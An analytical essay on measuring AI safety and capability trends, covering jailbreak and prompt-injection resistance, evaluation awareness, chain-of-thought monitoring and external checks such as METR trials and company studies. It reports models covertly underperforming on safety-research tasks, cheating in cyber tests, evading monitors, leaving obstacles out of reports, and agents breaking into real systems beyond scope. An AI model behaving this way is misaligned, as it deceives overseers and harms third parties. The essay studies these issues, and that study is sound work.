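Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, the results would almost exactly match AISI's figures even though the models were equally willing to attack. AISI did find that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, which suggests that skill doesn't explain the whole difference. Testers could separate skill from willingness by reporting attempts and successes for every model.

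Rates from different tests shouldn't be plotted on the same chart, even for one model. AISI reported in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations. It defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives Sol's rate as 12.6%. Plotting that figure beside Astra's 29.2% would show misbehaviour roughly doubling, whereas AISI's supply-chain test shows it rising more than fourfold.

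OpenAI reduces this problem by publishing new scores for older models alongside the latest model's, and it warns readers not to compare scores across system cards. But its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from AI attackers that it had instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts those models at a disadvantage, just as filtering a benchmark against one system does to that system. For half the prompts, OpenAI used an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. This tests whether Astra only learned to resist familiar attackers, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

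The list of failures that testers look for also changes. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found Astra covertly did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as capabilities research, a failure absent in Sol. If developers fix known failures and testers keep measuring only those, scores will improve while new failures go uncounted. AISI calls detecting new failures an "urgent and open technical question".

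The series of released models is also incomplete. GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deception than its predecessors in internal tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A chart of released models would show improvement from Sol to Astra and then roughly level results, without the setback in between. Leaving out GPT-6.1 Astra is fair when measuring what customers faced, since they never used it, but misleading when judging whether developers can reliably make each model better behaved than the last.

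### How long safeguards hold

A *universal jailbreak* is an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find one in a leading system and more than 7 hours to find one in another released six months later. Time is measured on a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that the later system took these experts about 40 times as long.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the result as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The result comes from two systems and one kind of request, biological misuse, which companies defend especially heavily, so it does not show that AI safeguards in general have become 40 times better. The earlier system was also broken through a weakness that was already public, so the 10-minute figure partly reflects how much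 attackers already knew. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It also reports that some recent systems still yielded to basic attacks, protection was often weaker for other kinds of request, and openly downloadable models were particularly hard to protect.

The strength of a safeguard also depends on how capable its attackers are. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Such a technique can shorten the time to a successful attack even if the safeguards stay the same.

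Small failure rates matter when an attacker can try repeatedly. *Prompt injections* are instructions hidden in material such as web pages to redirect an AI agent. OpenAI reports that resistance to them rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have needed about 18 tries for an even chance of success before the improvement and about 330 after it. This is real progress against someone who tries a few times by hand, but much less against someone who can automate thousands of attempts.

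### Models that recognise a test

A test of propensity works only if the system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, reported that the measured rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental OpenAI training run.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 2% of tests, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it recognised 20.6%, they would measure 7.9%, about a fifth lower, even though the model's behaviour outside tests had not changed. If it recognised 90%, they would measure 1%.

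Awareness could also have the opposite effect, because a model that recognises a simulated network may attack it on the grounds that nobody would be hurt. AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its supply-chain results, and this awareness could have raised or lowered Astra's 29.2%. The comparison with Sol is reliable only if the two models recognised the simulation about equally often, or if recognising it made little difference.

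Testers often detect awareness by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so these rates are probably too low. The chain of thought is also becoming less reliable as evidence. In OpenAI's tests at moderate reasoning length, Astra followed instructions to alter its chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. It was also less likely to write down incriminating information. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

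This matters for the result that favoured Astra because OpenAI's monitoring examines the chain of thought as well as the model's actions. If both models misbehaved equally often, but monitors caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 45% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags. A detection gap that large is unlikely, because many harmful actions can be detected without the chain of thought, and Astra evaded monitoring mainly when testers told it to. But the halving of flags would be stronger evidence that Astra misbehaves less if OpenAI also planted known misbehaviour from both models and reported what share the monitors caught.

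### Counting incidents

Incidents outside tests avoid some of these problems, but their number depends on what counts as an incident. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, giving them live internet access. It later found that some agents had gone beyond the challenge and targeted real people and organisations. AISI identified 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs and stated that they were not 19 separate incidents. The same events can therefore be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions.

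Raw counts also don't account for *exposure*, the number of opportunities a system had to misbehave. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. The comparison is fairly good evidence because AISI knows how many runs each model had. It may not apply to other settings, because nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. OpenAI says AISI identified this as a possible cause. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI's advice to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

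Reporting also changes over time. After news emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI disclosed several other cases, including a break-in at an Australian Medicare system and attempts on two American government websites. A chart by date of disclosure would show a burst of incidents, partly because the company had looked for them. If agents cause 100 incidents every year, and a company finds 10 in one year and 60 in the next because it improved its monitoring, its count rises sixfold even though the number of incidents hasn't changed.

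News coverage distorts counts in a similar way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers the launch of a model and reports no actual harm. A second entry on the same model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), followed four days later. Such entries help track public concern, but adding them up would make a much-discussed launch look more dangerous than a serious failure that nobody reported.

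A simple total also ignores severity. OpenAI found more than 50 instances of its agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites. If those were counted with the Hugging Face break-in, they would make up 98% of the total. Fixing them would seem to solve almost the whole problem without making another break-in less likely.

### Which safety claims support a direction

| Claim | Direction the evidence supports | Strength |
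|---|---|---|
| Newer models could do more harm if they or their users tried | less safe | strong |
| The best-protected models are harder to misuse than their predecessors | safer | moderate, with a setback in GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Recent OpenAI models are harder to monitor through their written reasoning | less safe | moderate, mostly from tests that encouraged evasion |
| Newer models are less inclined to misbehave | neither | AISI and OpenAI reached opposite results |
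| AI systems cause less harm in use | neither | no consistent count or measure of exposure |

The claim about dangerous capability is the strongest because it only requires ranking the models. Newer models completed tasks that older ones failed, and the models had little incentive to hide their ability when testers asked them to carry out attacks. The claim about propensity could become just as strong if testers put successive models in the same varied situations and checked how often each model recognised that it was being tested. The claim about harm requires records of how models are used and what damage results, which model tests cannot provide.

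"AI is getting safer" describes a trend only if the speaker specifies which of these claims is meant, or how much a stronger safeguard should count against a more dangerous capability. Someone worried about careless users may reasonably give most weight to the safeguards, while someone worried about a model acting on its own may give more weight to capability and the loss of monitoring.

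## Checking test trends against results outside the tests

Researchers can also check claims about capability against records of how people use AI systems. If benchmark scores track a real ability, they should predict results that the benchmark's designers did not choose. Psychologists call this *criterion validity*, the degree to which a test score predicts a separate outcome that matters. A university can check its entrance exam by seeing whether students with higher marks later do better in their courses. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues suggest a related check, *convergent validity*, which is agreement with other tests of similar things. But two entrance exams may agree only because the same coaching raises marks on both.

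Checking a trend requires comparisons from more than one date. A study of people working with and without AI at a single date shows whether the systems available then helped. Those systems could help a lot without having improved since the year before, or fail to help despite having improved rapidly from a low start.

### When agreement counts

Suppose three measures all show that a new system is better than an old one. Each would show this 90% of the time if the new system were better and 20% of the time if it were not. Starting from even odds, one such result raises the probability of a real improvement to 82%. If the measures' errors are independent, three results raise it to 99%. If all three share one fault and always go wrong together, the probability stays at 82%.

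Different measures can easily share a fault. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking in three different ways how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and the three sets of answers were moderately correlated. But the same people gave all of them, so anyone who overrates AI's help will probably do so three times. In an earlier METR trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

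The median respondent to the survey also put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. If people exaggerated by the same proportion for both dates, the increase would still be real. However, they gave both figures in 2026, after a year of publicity about better models, so their memories may partly reflect the benchmark charts that the survey could otherwise have been used to check. The answers weakly support the direction of the trend and are poor evidence of its size.

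### Code that passes the tests

Researchers can check a benchmark by keeping its tasks and changing how they are scored. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed 296 repairs from SWE-bench Verified written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years before, and didn't tell the maintainers who wrote each repair. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for the maintainers' strictness.

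Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points lower than the automated scores. Some rejected repairs were merely untidy, but others broke other parts of the software or failed to fix the fault.

Newer models still did better by the maintainers' standard, which supports the direction of the benchmark's trend. The evidence on the speed of improvement is weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The maintainers' standard could also change how similar models rank. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had 61 and 60 repairs that passed the automated tests, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

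The maintainers' errors are not fully independent of the benchmark's, since a model that had memorised the original repair would probably satisfy both the maintainers and the benchmark. METR also counted every repair that failed the automated tests as a rejection. It gave the models one attempt without feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the 24-point gap may be partly due to the instructions the models were given.

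### Timing developers with and without AI

METR has also run two trials in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports the results.

| Trial | Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
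| Late 2025 | 10 from the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

AI went from slowing the returning developers down to probably speeding them up, which supports the direction of the trend. METR considers the second trial an unreliable measure of the size of the speed-up, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

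A trial can miss progress completely if developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI cuts the time for three of them by 80% and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 24% of the developer's time overall, but the trial will show no saving if the developer withholds those three tasks. If a better model cuts the time for six of the ten tasks by 80%, it saves 48%, but the trial will still show no saving if the developer withholds all six.

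### From code to finished software

Company records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that takes effect only when someone merges it.

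Developers who were active in a given month wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests, merged or not, in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests per engineer and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Other things changed at the company too, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods, which average over the whole period since adoption, give 1.14 and 1.18, and neither is significant at the 5% level.

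The company's target gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company also had many new projects and set no limit on AI spending, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

The effect of AI on output grew from 1.51 times after three months of use to 1.99 times after nine. To test whether better models caused this growth, He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after three model releases, but they found an equally large jump after an imaginary release in August 2025. The study is good evidence that AI increased output at this company. However, it can't separate the effect of better models from that of heavier use, so it doesn't show the direction or size of the trend in capability.

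Merging also became a weaker check on quality. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Suppose an AI author and a reviewer both check the author's work, and each misses 10% of the faults. Only 1% of faults get past both if their blind spots are unrelated, but 10% do if the reviewer is a similar model with the same blind spots. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't increase, which is somewhat reassuring, but some faults take longer to appear.

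In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of software production. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier, and covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Autocomplete raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding the second generation brought the increase to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. The gains were much smaller at later stages of production.

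| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

This study measures successive tools in the same way and finds that each generation increased commits. The evidence of a directional trend is weaker for releases, which rose by 10% with autocomplete and by 20% with the second generation. Those two gains account for the 30% total, so the third generation made no visible difference to releases. The gains were smallest at the stages nearest to what customers receive. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase may reflect busy periods, though the researchers matched developers on recent activity to reduce this problem.

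Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI has not sped up, such as review. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If code and review have equal weight, this corresponds to

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3).

When code and review are both 1, output is 1. If review stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and adding more code beyond that has no noticeable effect. Doubling both code and review would double output. An analyst who looked only at releases could therefore wrongly conclude that AI had stopped improving at programming, when review had become the limit.

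Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has increased on three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined and changed little on the fourth. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of them. The applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

### Research and laboratory work

There is no automatic test for good research, so experts have to judge it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the questions behind two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

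The authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents failed because of poor judgement, giving up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and finishing with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions.

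Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail. An agent that could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time would still fail both attempts 49% of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. The study can't show the direction or size of a trend, because no earlier model attempted these questions. It could become the first point in a series if later models attempt similar questions.

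The agents also had access to an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have appeared to agree with the graders. The AI reviewer would have to accept some good papers to show that it can recognise good research.

Laboratory work is further from what benchmarks can score. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, which the researchers chose for their results on biology benchmarks. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that represent the steps of making a virus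 from a known genetic sequence.

The main outcome was whether people completed all three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference could also be chance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

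Only nine people completed the main outcome, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Its results still make a very large benefit unlikely, even though models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. This discrepancy may be partly because the benchmarks don't measure practical skill, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial covers a single summer, so it can't show whether the benefit is growing or shrinking, and its result may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

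### Capability, usefulness and diffusion

Results like these fit an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology". Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as a language model, from building a product with it, such as a code editor, and from *diffusion*, in which people adopt the product and adapt to it. He notes that a model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society.

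On this view, a model's test performance, its usefulness at work and its effect on society are different quantities that can change at different speeds. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes a claim close to Naam's, that easily measured tasks tend not to resemble professional work. The study by Kirgis and colleagues seems to support this, but Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check on their view.

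Capability and usefulness can move at different speeds, partly because people need to check AI's work. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours. An AI system can do it in seconds, but checking the result takes three hours, and the person has to do the whole job if the system has failed. With a failure rate of 50%, the job takes eight hours on average. At 20% it takes five hours, and at 5% it takes three and a half. Further improvement in the model can save at most another half hour. If the person then decides that checking is unnecessary, the time falls to almost nothing, although the model hasn't changed.

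Defenders of the benchmark trends can argue that the adoption of AI, the review of its work and the organisation of firms lag behind what AI can do. One group of researchers compares its results with the history of computers in business, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work and trained their staff. If AI follows the same pattern, the modest effects measured so far would be early signs of a larger change. *AI's Reliability Gap* counters that software developers face few of the usual obstacles to adoption, or have already overcome them, and still see modest returns.

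A company could test these explanations by keeping some of its staff on an old model. Those staff should keep getting more out of it as they reorganise their work if slow adaptation is the main limit, but their gains should level off until they get a better one if the limit is the model's reliability. He and colleagues could not make this comparison because the company's records don't show which model each developer used.

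Better reporting of test results would also help organisations predict how useful an AI system will be to them. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) recommends that AI providers publish performance by task category, so that each organisation can weight the categories according to its own work.

### Revenue and adoption

Revenue is another measure from outside the tests, and its advantage is that customers are spending their own money. But revenue is the number of customers multiplied by average use per customer and the price, and a company can change all three without improving its model. It can gain customers through marketing, by entering a new country, or by adding its model to software that people already have. If it halves the price and total use triples, revenue rises by 50%. Revenue can also stay flat when the model improves, if competitors force the price down.

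Spending can also grow much faster than the output it pays for. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Over the same months, pull requests per developer grew by a factor of about 1.7. Using Anthropic's revenue from these developers to measure their growth in output would have overstated it about twelvefold.

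Adoption figures count everyone who uses AI, including people whose employers require it. He et al. mention that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* puts adoption at 88% of enterprises, so that figure can rise by only 12 more percentage points, however much the models improve. The same article reports that AI agents still fail about a third of attempts on structured benchmarks.

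Comparing companies' revenues is no better for ranking their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking and that competition is moving towards cost, reliability and usefulness in practice, so a company may outsell its rivals just because its product is cheaper.

Revenue and adoption are therefore weak evidence of a trend's direction and almost no evidence of its size. They still have some value because their errors differ from those of benchmarks. For example, a faulty answer key doesn't make customers renew a contract. If firms that measure their own results renewed at an unchanged price, that would be good evidence that the product is useful. First purchases are less informative because buyers may choose a model for its benchmark scores, as Hong and colleagues did for their trial.
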